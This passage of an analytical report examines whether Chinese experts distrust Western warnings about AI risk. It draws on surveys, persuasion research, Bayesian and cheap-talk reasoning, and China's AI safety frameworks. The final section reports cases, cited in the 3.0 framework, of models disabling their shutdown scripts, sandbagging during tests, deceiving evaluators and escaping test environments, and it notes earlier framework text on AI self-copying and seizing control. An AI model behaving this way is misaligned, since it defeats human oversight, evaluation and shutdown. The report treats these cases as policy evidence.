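*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports the survey that came closest to the question, though it is now seven years old. Of the 3,030 people contacted, who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 524 answered at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. Each respondent saw five organizations drawn at random from a list and rated how much they would trust each one, if it could strongly shape advanced AI, to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

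Among the researchers surveyed, those who took their first degree in China trusted Western technology companies more than those who took it in the United States, with average trust scores of 1.56 and 1.16. They also trusted Chinese technology companies more, with averages of 1.29 and 0.46. The China-educated researchers gave OpenAI 1.81 but the US government only 1.00.

These averages come from very few answers, 21 for OpenAI and 19 for the US government. The gap between OpenAI and the US government is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. The gaps between OpenAI and the Chinese company Tencent (1.59), and between the US government (1.00) and the Chinese government (1.30), could easily be due to chance.

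Respondents to the same survey rated how important it was to manage various problems over the next ten years. For making AI "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values", the average rating was 2.53 out of 3 among those educated in China and 2.19 among those educated in the US. This difference may also be due to chance, but there is no sign that those educated in China cared less.

Very few of the respondents worked in China. Only those doing research in China or the United States rated the two countries' armed forces, and 10 of those 126 ratings came from China. Many of the China-educated respondents had probably moved abroad, perhaps because they liked what American companies and universities offered. The survey was also conducted three years before the chip controls and before Anthropic existed.

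A researcher might also think OpenAI is honest about the dangers of advanced AI and still not trust it to control the technology.

The figures fit ChinaTalk's view that Chinese engineers only recently stopped trusting their American colleagues. Repeating the 2019 questions would test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

### What researchers worry about

A larger and more recent survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), included about 300 people working in China. They made up 8% of the 3,765 respondents who named the country they worked in. The research team invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take part in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. The questionnaire was only in English, so it probably missed Chinese researchers who rarely work in that language.

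When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only about 3% of those who answered named existential risk. In the full list of answers, given in Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, hype (exaggerated claims about AI) ranked slightly higher at 5.1%. Geopolitics came almost last at 0.2%, or about seven people worldwide.

The question allowed only one answer, so the 97% of researchers who did not choose extinction do not necessarily dismiss the danger. Some may think extinction quite likely but worry more about misinformation. The question was also about AI, not about the people who warn against it, so the low figure for geopolitics does not show that few researchers suspect the warnings are part of a plan to contain China.

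The team compared the answers by gender, type of employer and three attitudes, but not by country. Publishing the Chinese answers separately would be easy and useful, but there are probably too few to support firm conclusions. If the Chinese respondents answered like everyone else, only about ten of them named existential risk.

The best-known survey of this kind, by the research group AI Impacts, questioned 2,778 researchers and led to headlines about a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organization focused on existential risk ran it and that it treated researchers as forecasters. The 5% figure does not separate Chinese researchers from the rest. A separate figure would measure their belief in the danger but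 not their suspicion of motives, since a researcher in Beijing could put the risk at 20% and still think Amodei was using it to sell Claude.

### Students at two elite universities

For *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?*, Corvino and Li (2024) surveyed 1,028 students on 18–20 April 2024, about half at Tsinghua University and half at Peking University. They recruited the students through online forums open only to members of each university and paid them 3 to 20 yuan each.

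Corvino and Li took much of their wording from American polls by YouGov and Rethink Priorities, and compared their results with those polls and an international Ipsos poll.

| Question | Chinese students, 2024 | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% yes, 7% no | Ipsos, 2022: 35% saw more benefits than harms |
| Should developers pause large AI systems for six months? | 35% yes, 43% no | YouGov, 2023: 58–61% yes, 19–23% no |
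| Should the government regulate AI? | 85% yes, 6% no | Rethink Priorities, 2023: 70% yes, 21% no |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% yes, 64% no | YouGov, 2023: 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Does AI worry you in daily life? | 31% yes, 49% little or not at all | Rethink Priorities, 2023: 72% little or not at all |

The students were much more hopeful about AI than the Americans and less afraid that it would destroy humanity, but they seem to have worried more about it in daily life. The students attended elite universities, while the American polls covered adults of all ages and levels of education and were at least a year older, which may explain some of the differences.

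How the students ranked extinction risk from AI also depended on what it was compared with. When they ranked possible causes of human extinction, they put misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. Americans had done the same in the Rethink Priorities poll. But when the students ranked the dangers of AI itself, existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

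Corvino and Li asked students whether they agreed that "AI will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". About 61% disagreed and 26% agreed. They take this as support for cooperation, which is the natural reading, but the true support may be lower because students who expected AI to be unsafe whatever the two governments did would also have disagreed.

None of these questions mentioned who had been issuing warnings. The question about a pause came from the 2023 open letter, but its published wording did not name the letter or its signatories. A student could have opposed a pause because they distrusted Elon Musk, who signed the letter, or because they wanted better chatbots.

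Zeng Yi's April 2023 survey recorded people's reasons for opposing a pause. Corvino and Li report figures, apparently from the same survey, showing that about 27% of respondents supported a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models. But 91% thought that every large model used in social services should have to follow a framework for ethics, safety and governance. Many people who opposed the pause must therefore have wanted binding rules, and doubts about a pause as the remedy explain their opposition at least as well as distrust of the people who proposed it does.

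In May 2023, Zeng's centre published another survey of students and scholars in AI-related fields, this one about "strong AI", a term that covered everything from human-level AI to superintelligence. About 76% thought that people could build it, but most did not expect it before 2050. People with that expectation have little reason to be alarmed now, whatever they think of those giving the warnings.

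### Collections of statements and articles

Several writers have collected what Chinese experts say in public instead of asking them questions. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, compiled statements by officials and experts in the United States and China. For China, they searched for the term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They found experts in both countries who were concerned about AGI, an intelligence explosion and loss of control. In one of the Chinese statements, from 2020, Fang Binxing of Guangzhou University warned that AI systems defending their "right to survive" might fight human beings.

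Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they explain that they did not try to describe the debate about whether such risks are plausible. Their collection therefore cannot show how common such views are. If China had 1,000 influential AI experts, a search like this could produce the same dozen striking quotations whether 30 or 600 of them had warned of catastrophe. A professor who had called the warnings an American plot would have appeared only if he had also acknowledged the danger.

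Wasil and Durgin write that "some influential minority" of Chinese scholars has expressed concern about existential risks. This is a sensible impression, but it is not based on a count of scholars' views. A later paper, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), cites them for finding such concern "expressed in each" country. The citation is accurate, but readers could easily mistake it for a claim that Chinese experts in general are concerned, which Wasil and Durgin's study cannot support.

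*Logogram*'s article *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* has the same limitation, because its author picked three scientists who were "among the most vocal" on safety. The Global Times, by contrast, looked for experts who would criticize Amodei. Neither source can show how many experts hold views in between.

*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, written by a GovAI fellow and published by AI Frontiers in May 2026, examined 61 articles and posts from mainland China about four Western essays on advanced AI. One was Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology", published that January, which described the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. The day after it appeared, a popular WeChat account summarized it faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

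About 85% of the 61 items took no position on the essay they discussed. The study describes this as serious and sympathetic engagement, but an article that takes no position may be neither sympathetic nor hostile. The study does not report how many of the other nine or so were hostile.

Many of these readers had also seen an altered text. Only 43% of the items mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is central to all four essays, and only 18% of those on "The Adolescence of Technology" did. A financial news site published a nearly complete translation but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party, and a headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities".

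Readers of such a version see the warning about AI but not the strategy against China, so they have much less reason to suspect an attempt to contain China. Differences in what people could read may partly explain why the reception was friendly in January and angry in September. By September, the Global Times itself was quoting Amodei's proposals to restrict China.

The study covers media, mostly technology media, whose editors want readers and may find superintelligence more interesting than diplomacy. It is still good evidence that Chinese writers don't automatically treat Western warnings as hostile.

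### Why the other surveys cannot fill the gap

Surveys regularly find that people in China like AI. KPMG's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that Chinese respondents gave some of the highest scores for trust, acceptance, excitement and optimism. According to Yicai's *China Is Making Most Effective Use of AI in Research*, the publisher Elsevier surveyed more than 3,200 researchers and found that 68% of Chinese researchers thought AI tools gave them more choices, compared with 29% of American researchers.

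People can be enthusiastic about AI and still believe it needs strict control, so high trust in AI doesn't imply distrust of those who warn against it. Most of the students in Corvino and Li's study expected AI to do more good than harm, and even more of them wanted the government to regulate it.

In interviews for Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, some Chinese users said they felt safer with Chinese AI tools because "you never know where your data goes" with foreign ones. This distrust of foreign products is poor evidence that they distrust Western safety warnings, since it might make them quicker than others to believe a warning that American AI is dangerous.

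Students' views are a poor guide to researchers' views, though some of the students who answered in 2024 may now work at Chinese AI companies. Nobody had accused the students of distillation, and most did not need American chips for their work. Familiarity with AI may also matter. Tsinghua students reported knowing more about AI than Peking University students did, and were less likely to expect it to become more intelligent than people.

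Public opinion is an even weaker guide to what policymakers think. In the United States, YouGov found a clear majority for a pause in 2023, but three years later President Trump rejected even a slowdown. In another American poll that Corvino and Li cite, 71% of adults disapproved of Nvidia selling high-performance chips to China, but Trump was open to such sales. If polls predict policy this badly in a country with elections, they are unlikely to show what Chinese policymakers think of Western AI companies such as Anthropic.

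### Self-censorship

People in China may also give pollsters answers they consider safe. Corvino and Li's survey was anonymous, but students had to provide their WeChat IDs to be paid. Corvino and Li acknowledge that this bias was hard to control for, and that the strong support for regulation and cooperation matched the government's preferences.

Fear is probably not the main reason for those answers. American polls have also found large majorities for regulation, up to 82% in one from 2022. The students chose surveillance as the most worrying risk of AI even though the Chinese state runs a vast surveillance system, which suggests they answered candidly. They may, however, have been thinking of surveillance by companies.

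A survey question about American motives would be more delicate. Researchers who disagree with the state media about Amodei have more reason to keep quiet than those who agree, so a survey would probably overstate suspicion. It may also overstate concern about the danger itself. The leadership says that AI must remain under human control, so a researcher who considers loss of control a fantasy might not want to say so to a stranger.

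Pollsters can use a list experiment in such cases. They randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Dario Amodei sincerely fears AI". People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.5, about 40% of the second group agree with the sensitive statement.

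This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 150 people in each group and typical variation in their answers, the margin of error would be about 23 percentage points either way, so the true figure in this example could be anywhere from 17% to 63%. The method needs well over a thousand respondents to be of much use.

### A survey that would measure the suspicion

A good survey would begin with a defined population, such as everyone at an institution in mainland China who had a paper accepted at a major AI conference in the past two years. The survey team could draw names from the published author lists. Engineers who do not publish and members of the government's advisory bodies would each need a separate sample, and the advisers might agree only to interviews. The team should report results for the three groups separately.

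It should ask its questions in Chinese, collect no WeChat IDs and always offer "don't know" as an answer. Each question should describe the danger instead of relying on the ambiguous word *anquan*. The main questions could be these:

1. How likely is it, in percent, that within 20 years people will lose control of an AI system and it will cause a catastrophe?
2. Have you read "We Must Pace the Frontier" in full, in a Chinese translation, in a summary, or not at all?
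3. How far does Dario Amodei believe his own warnings about AI? How far do Sam Altman and Yoshua Bengio believe theirs?
4. How important was each of these to Amodei's decision to publish the essay: fear of AI, holding back China, Anthropic's profits, his own reputation?
5. Would you support a limit on the speed of frontier AI development that applied equally to American and Chinese companies?

The question about the danger has to come before any names, so that feelings about Amodei do not influence the answer. Respondents should rate each motive separately, because he may have several. Asking respondents what they have read would show whether people who saw a shortened translation are less suspicious than those who read the whole essay.

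An experiment could then test whether the source of a warning changes how people receive it. Every respondent would read the same sentence, for example "People could lose control of advanced AI, with catastrophic results for humanity." One group would see no source, and three others would each see one name: Amodei, Bengio or Andrew Yao. A fifth group would see Amodei's name with a note that he also supports restrictions on chip sales to China. All respondents would say how likely the warning was to be true, and those shown a name would also say how sincere that person was.

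Amodei, Yao and Bengio have all given warnings of this kind, so the team could find wording that fits each of them without deceiving anyone. Comparing Amodei with Yao would show how much less people trust an American executive than a respected Chinese scientist. Including Bengio, a Western academic, would help separate distrust of companies from distrust of the West. The note about chips would show how much of the suspicion comes from Amodei's position on China.

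The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. The team would need about 385 respondents in each of five groups, or roughly 1,900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who believe the warning. O'Donovan and colleagues sent almost 100,000 invitations worldwide and received about 300 answers from people who said they worked in China. With 300 respondents divided among five groups, the team could reliably detect only differences of about 25 percentage points or more. With a sample of that size, it would be better to compare only Amodei and Yao, which would let the team detect differences of about 16 points or more.

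Surveys should ask American researchers the same questions, because critics in the United States also accuse Anthropic of protecting its market. If American researchers were as suspicious of its motives as Chinese researchers, nationality would explain little of the distrust.

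## How a suspected motive changes what a listener believes

Nobody has measured how many Chinese experts suspect the motives of people who warn about AI. But anyone can work out how much a given degree of suspicion should weaken a warning, and psychologists have studied how much distrust of a source actually weakens its message on other subjects.

Listeners who cannot check a claim have to rely on source credibility, or how far they think the speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it. They may trust a speaker's knowledge but doubt their candour, or the reverse. Eric Xu of Huawei credited American developers with knowledge when he said perhaps only they knew how advanced their models were. The Global Times doubted Amodei's candour when it accused him of a hidden agenda.

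People may also distrust a company for reasons that have little to do with its warnings. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which DeepSeek's Liu Shengyu distrusts what Anthropic and OpenAI would do with powerful AI, but not what they say about its power.

A motive matters if it would have led the speaker to give the same warning even if the warning were false. The listener then learns little from hearing the warning, though it may still be true. The Global Times reporter Chen treated motive and truth as separate questions in an article that was otherwise hostile to Washington, writing that declaring a winner in the AI race would clearly not make the shared risks any less real.

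### Articles credited to Oppenheimer and Pravda

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students at Yale University articles on four disputed questions, including whether a practicable atomic-powered submarine could be built at the time. Each question had two articles, one arguing yes and one arguing no, based on essentially the same facts. Each article ended with the name of its supposed source. Some students read that the submarine article came from J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Others read the same article attributed to Pravda, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper.

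Five days earlier, the students had filled in a seemingly unrelated opinion survey that also asked them to rate a long list of sources. Of these students, 93.7% considered Oppenheimer trustworthy and 1.3% considered Pravda trustworthy. They answered questions about their opinions and the facts immediately after reading the articles, and again four weeks later without advance notice. The main analysis covers the 61 students who attended all three sessions. Each read four articles, giving 244 cases, half with a trusted source and half with a distrusted one.

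Immediately after reading, students had moved towards the article's position in 23.0% of cases with a trusted source and 6.6% with a distrusted one, after subtracting cases where they moved the other way. The difference was largest on submarines, with 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for Pravda. But on the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist whom few students trusted was slightly more persuasive than Fortune magazine.

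The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, answering 84.0% and 81.5% of the quiz questions correctly. Hovland and Weiss describe the distrustful reader as thinking "I know what he is saying, but I don't believe it". Many Chinese readers know the Western arguments about AI well, so if they react the same way, explaining the arguments again is unlikely to persuade them.

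After four weeks, the difference between the sources had almost disappeared. Net agreement had fallen to 12.3% for the trusted sources and risen to 14.0% for the distrusted ones. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss argued that the students still remembered the content but no longer automatically connected it with the source, so they had less reason to reject it.

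Distrusted warnings about AI might therefore become more persuasive over time, but Amodei's are less likely to. Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people associate a speaker so closely with a position that the issue itself reminds them of him. The biographical memoir *Carl Iver Hovland* mentions a follow-up experiment that Hovland ran with his student Herbert Kelman. When they reminded people who had spoken, trusted speakers were again more persuasive than distrusted ones. Chinese newspapers that criticize the slowdown usually name Amodei, which keeps reminding readers who gave the warnings. Later psychologists have also had mixed success in reproducing the sleeper effect.

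The Yale experiment cannot separate doubts about a source's knowledge from doubts about its honesty. Oppenheimer knew far more about atomic power than a newspaper editor, so students may have discounted Pravda for ignorance as well as for propaganda. Hovland and Weiss also had no group that read the articles without a named source, so they could not tell whether Oppenheimer's name made the article more persuasive or Pravda's made it less so.

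The US Navy launched an atomic-powered submarine in January 1954. A student who sensibly distrusted Pravda, and for that reason rejected its article saying such a submarine could be built, reached the wrong conclusion.

### Peace plans credited to an adversary

Amodei asked his readers to support a plan as well as believe a claim, and people may also judge a plan by who proposed it. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) studied "reactive devaluation", the tendency to think less of a compromise because an adversary proposed it.

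In the first of three studies, Israeli Jews evaluated a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who believed it came from their own government. In the second, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs evaluated a Palestinian plan, and both groups rated it lower when they thought the other side had written it.

Political views mattered as well as nationality. When a proposal supposedly came from Israel's dovish government, Arabs and Jewish "hawks" saw it as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but Jewish "doves" did not. The hawks therefore devalued a plan they attributed to their own government. American critics of Anthropic may react similarly when they reject a slowdown because of who is asking for it.

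The author's name made a difference in these studies even though participants could read the plans, possibly because the text of an agreement leaves much open. In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposed them. "Effective verification" could suggest American inspectors in Chinese data centres if Amodei proposes it, and mutual inspections if Andrew Yao does. Such differences would be a reason to spell out the terms of a slowdown in detail, whoever writes them.

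*Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010), another study of Israeli attitudes, argues that it is "not necessarily irrational" to believe that what is good for an opponent is bad for oneself. When people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is useful information. This argument is strongest where one side's gain is the other's loss, so it applies well to a ban on chip sales that Amodei expects to widen the American lead. It is weaker for a rule against AI systems that nobody can stop, because an opponent who would also suffer from such a system has an honest reason to want the rule.

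The Yale experiment and the Israeli studies did not concern AI or include Chinese participants. They make it plausible that people in China would also be less likely to believe a warning or support a remedy that carries a distrusted name, but the effect there could be quite different in size.

### A worked example

A calculation can show how much suspicion ought to matter to a listener who reasons consistently. All the numbers here are invented.

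A listener initially thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a danger is serious. A sincere warner gives a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it isn't, since honest people sometimes make mistakes. A strategic warner gives one with probability 0.9 in either case. The listener doesn't know which kind of warner is speaking.

Suppose the listener puts the chance that the warner is strategic at 0.5.

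1. If the danger is serious, both kinds of warner speak up with probability 0.9. The probability of a serious danger and a warning together is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27.
2. If it is not serious, the probability of a warning is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5. The probability of no serious danger and a warning together is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.
3. Having heard the warning, the listener should believe in the danger with probability 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.35), or about 0.44.

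The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Chance that the warner is strategic | Probability of a warning if the danger is serious | Probability of a warning if it is not | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.32 |

However suspicious the listener becomes, their belief that AI is dangerous never falls below its starting value of 0.3. A warning that the speaker would have given whether or not there was danger is no reason to change that belief in either direction. The listener would end up less worried only if they thought strategic speakers warn more often when there is no danger. Even if the warnings are a plot, it doesn't follow that AI is safe.

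The warning should also make this listener more suspicious of the person who gave it, because a strategic person nearly always warns, while a sincere one usually keeps quiet unless the danger is real. If the listener initially thought the warner was equally likely to be strategic or sincere, the probability of strategic rises to about 0.73. Repeated alarms can therefore damage a speaker's credibility even if none has proved false.

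A listener can also doubt a warning while trusting the person who gives it. A second listener might trust the warner completely but start with a belief of only 0.05, which the warning would raise to 0.32, the same as in the last row of the table. The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?* includes the view of Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have limited computing power and so think AI is a long way from escaping its developers' control. An engineer who thinks so may be unmoved by Amodei's essay without suspecting him of anything. A more trusted speaker would do little to persuade that engineer, who needs a reason to expect the danger sooner.

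A second warning raises a listener's belief much less if the listener thinks the two speakers are acting together. If each speaker independently has a 0.5 chance of being strategic, hearing both warnings raises belief to 0.58. If the speakers are either both sincere or both strategic, belief reaches only 0.46, barely more than after one warning. According to CNA, China Daily called the appeals by Amodei, Altman and Musk a "coordinated play". Readers who accept that description have little reason to give much weight to the three executives' agreement.

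The same caution applies to accusations against Amodei. *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, republished the Global Times interviews with Xiang Ligang and others, as did People's Daily Online. The criticism appeared in three outlets, but it all came from people the Global Times chose to interview.

### Cheap talk

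Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that a speaker can send without giving anything up and that the listener cannot verify. "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey some information through such messages, but not all of it.

In a simple version of their model, an expert knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, where every level is equally likely. The listener wants precautions that match the danger, and the expert wants precautions 0.1 higher. If the listener believed exact figures, the expert would add 0.1 to each one. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.1, so the expert would add more, and the listener therefore cannot believe exact figures.

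The expert can credibly send a rough message, saying only whether the danger is above or below 0.3. The listener then sets precautions at the midpoint of the range indicated, which is 0.65 for a high danger and 0.15 for a low one. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the expert wants precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Above 0.3 the expert prefers to say "high", and below it "low", so both messages are truthful. But if the expert wants precautions 0.25 or more above what the listener wants, even the rough message becomes worthless.

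This suggests how a moderately distrustful reader in Beijing might treat Amodei's prediction that in six to twelve months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet. The reader could accept that Amodei sees a considerable danger but ignore his timeline. A reader who thinks Amodei's interests are far from China's should ignore the whole prediction unless other evidence supports it.

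Offers can also be weak evidence of a speaker's motives. Fudan University describes a proposed pause that would take effect only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped. The condition may be sensible, but a company making such an offer gives up nothing until the others accept. A company that expected them to refuse could make the same offer with no intention of pausing.

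### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that a sincere party would take but an insincere one would find too damaging to imitate. The political scientist Andrew Kydd studied such signals between states in "Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation" (2000). His main example was the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to lopsided missile cuts and withdrew troops from Eastern Europe. A government planning to attack the West would have been very reluctant to give up these forces, so Western leaders had reason to become less suspicious. A much smaller concession would have reassured them less, because an aggressive government might have made it to put them off their guard.

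The worked example can include an act of this kind, such as giving up a profitable product. Suppose the sincere warner gives up the product with probability 0.5 if the danger is serious and 0.05 if it isn't, while the strategic one does so with probability 0.05 in both cases. Given the warner's type and whether the danger is serious, the act and the warning are independent, so their probabilities can be multiplied. The listener again starts with a 0.5 probability that the warner is strategic.

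1. If the danger is serious, the sincere warner both warns and acts with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the strategic one with probability 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The average is 0.2475.
2. If it is not serious, the figures are 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. The average is 0.025.
3. Multiplying by the starting probabilities gives 0.3 × 0.2475 = 0.07425 and 0.7 × 0.025 = 0.0175.
4. Belief after the warning and the act is 0.07425 ÷ (0.07425 + 0.0175), or about 0.81.

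The warning alone raised the listener's belief to only 0.44. With the act, the listener ends up slightly more worried than someone who trusted the warner completely but saw no act, and the chance that the warner is strategic falls to about 0.25. If the warner could have acted but did not, belief drops to 0.37.

These results depend on how hard the act is to imitate and how suspicious the listener is at the start. If the strategic warner also performed the act half the time, the warning and the act together would raise belief to only 0.46. A listener who initially put the chance that the warner was strategic at 0.9 would reach a belief of 0.47 after the same act, so one sacrifice may not be enough to persuade someone deeply suspicious.

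Whether an act is a sacrifice also depends on the motive the listener suspects. A company that cares only about sales gives up something it wants when it shelves a model, as OpenAI did. Such a company would give up little by supporting the sale of advanced chips to China if it made no chips, but someone who wanted to contain China would be undermining their own goal. Listeners should therefore ask which suspicion an act would help rule out.

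Listeners should also notice who made the sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on research at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces Coxon's post saying that neither company was acting responsibly. His sacrifice therefore adds more credibility to his own warning than to Amodei's.

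### Evidence that a listener can check

A speaker's motive matters when the listener has only the speaker's word, and much less when the listener can check the evidence. If an American company publishes a method for making an open-weight model help with a cyberattack, an engineer in Shanghai can download the model and test the method. The result will be the same whether the company wanted to protect the public, hurt a competitor or please the US government.

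Suppose the listener in the worked example runs a test that indicates danger with probability 0.8 if the danger is serious and 0.1 if it isn't. A positive result multiplies the odds of serious danger by eight, whoever suggested the test. It raises the very suspicious listener's probability of serious danger from 0.32 after the warning to 0.79, the same level a completely trusting listener reached from the warning alone.

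A dishonest source can mislead people with true evidence by choosing what to show them. If a harmless model fails each of 20 independent tests with probability 0.05, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. A tester who reports only a failed test can make the model look dangerous, and repeating that test may confirm the result. To guard against this, the listener needs to know which tests were planned and how the model did on all of them. It also helps if the listener can choose some new tests.

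Chinese listeners still have to take someone else's word for much of the evidence about closed American models. Amodei's plan to admit independent evaluators could help, but someone in Beijing who distrusted Anthropic would still have to trust the evaluators. According to CNA, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside its own companies. It relies on state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing, and foreigners might also hesitate to trust the results.

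Americans can test the open-weight models that Chinese companies release for dangers, even if they can't verify whether China keeps a promise to slow down AI development. Asked about Chinese commitments on AI, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The tests may show how dangerous the released models are, but not whether a laboratory is secretly training a stronger one.

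American politicians apply the same suspicion to China. Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, wrote that China's leaders were "actively working to exploit Americans' fears" about AI and would gladly watch the United States scare itself into slowing down, according to The Week. On her view, a Chinese official's warning about AI would be meant to weaken America, so Americans would have little reason to believe it. But American suspicion gives no more reason to conclude that AI is safe than Chinese suspicion does.

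### A slowdown and chip controls in one essay

Amodei's request for chip controls should weaken his warning more if sincere people would rarely make the same request. Under the earlier invented figures, 90% of strategic warners and 60% of sincere ones would ask for the controls. If those rates hold whether or not the danger is serious, a listener who first thought the warner equally likely to be strategic or sincere should raise the chance that he is strategic from 50% to 60%. The listener's belief in the danger after the warning is then 40% instead of 44%, a small difference. But if the listener thinks only 10% of sincere warners would ask for the controls, the chance that the warner is strategic rises to 90% and belief in the danger falls to 32%.

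Chinese and American readers can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same essay without either side reasoning badly, because they disagree about how sincerely frightened people act. Xiang Ligang thinks it makes no sense to seek China's cooperation while restricting its technology, so he would presumably choose a figure near 0.1. A reader who has met many Americans who fear both AI and authoritarian governments would choose a higher one.

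Amodei could not easily remove the suspicion by giving up something he wants. Dropping his request for chip controls would show that containing China wasn't his main aim. But he sincerely believes that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, so he would be reluctant to drop the request even if his fear of AI were entirely genuine. Listeners can therefore learn little about that fear from his keeping it. They would learn more if he accepted a limit on American development that did not depend on the size of the American lead, though he might refuse that for the same reason.

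When one essay contains both requests, it is hard to see where regulation ends and the pursuit of advantage begins. Months before the essay appeared, Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar of relations with the United States, spoke of concerns over technology controls in China-US Focus' *AI Competition and Consensus* (2026). He also said that the two countries share important interests in AI and that agreements between them could become part of multilateral frameworks. A rule that bound all participants equally would be easier to judge on its merits than one that came with restrictions on a single country.

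## Whether suspicion has kept China from acting on the warnings

On 13 September 2026 the Global Times attacked Amodei's essay as a Cold War plan. The next day China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers several of the dangers Amodei had described. TC260 drafted the framework with research bodies and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua (新华网).

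The committee can't have written the framework over a weekend, so it was not a reply to the essay. But officials still published it while the state press was denouncing an American for voicing similar fears, so suspicion did not stop them from describing the danger. Whether it has stopped them from acting on it depends on what the documents require and what China will agree to do with other countries.

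### Three versions of the framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists loss of control last among its ethical risks, describing a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and become self-aware, "attempting to seize control from humans". A table at the end matches each risk with technical countermeasures. The entry for loss of control is a single clause calling for emergency controls on AI used by government departments, in critical infrastructure and in areas affecting public safety. Such controls might help an operator shut down a faulty system in a power station, but they would do little about an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere.

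The committee warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It said developers should therefore keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training and improve their ability to trace what customers use their systems for.

Version 2.0, from September 2025, described loss of control as more abrupt. In the English text quoted by China Daily, AI might undergo "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" before it starts to seek power. The committee also added a principle about preventing loss of control. The principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival, according to an expert commentary on the CAC's website, cited in a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

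The Carnegie Endowment found that version 2.0 discussed catastrophic risks in more depth, and quotes a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here "loss of control" means that people can no longer keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, rather than that nobody can stop a machine. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) quotes the committee's call for "consensus-based guidelines" on catastrophic risks. In 2026 the committee still listed such guidelines as something to study.

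The biggest change in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is that it treats misbehaving models as a present problem. The preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself recursively, and that people need to watch whether they will lose control of its speed and direction. The framework's list of technical faults includes models that deceive their evaluators, hide their abilities or refuse instructions, alongside models that make things up.

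A box in the same chapter describes cases from "industry reports". Some models altered or disabled the script meant to shut them down, some deliberately did worse once they noticed they were being tested, and others broke out of their test environments into real outside systems to improve their scores. The box names no company, but the last case closely resembles the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and the American group Palisade Research reported a case like the first in 2025. Chinese regulators seem to have relied on evidence from American companies and researchers in a document meant to guide Chinese developers, which they would have had little reason to do if they thought the Americans had invented the danger.

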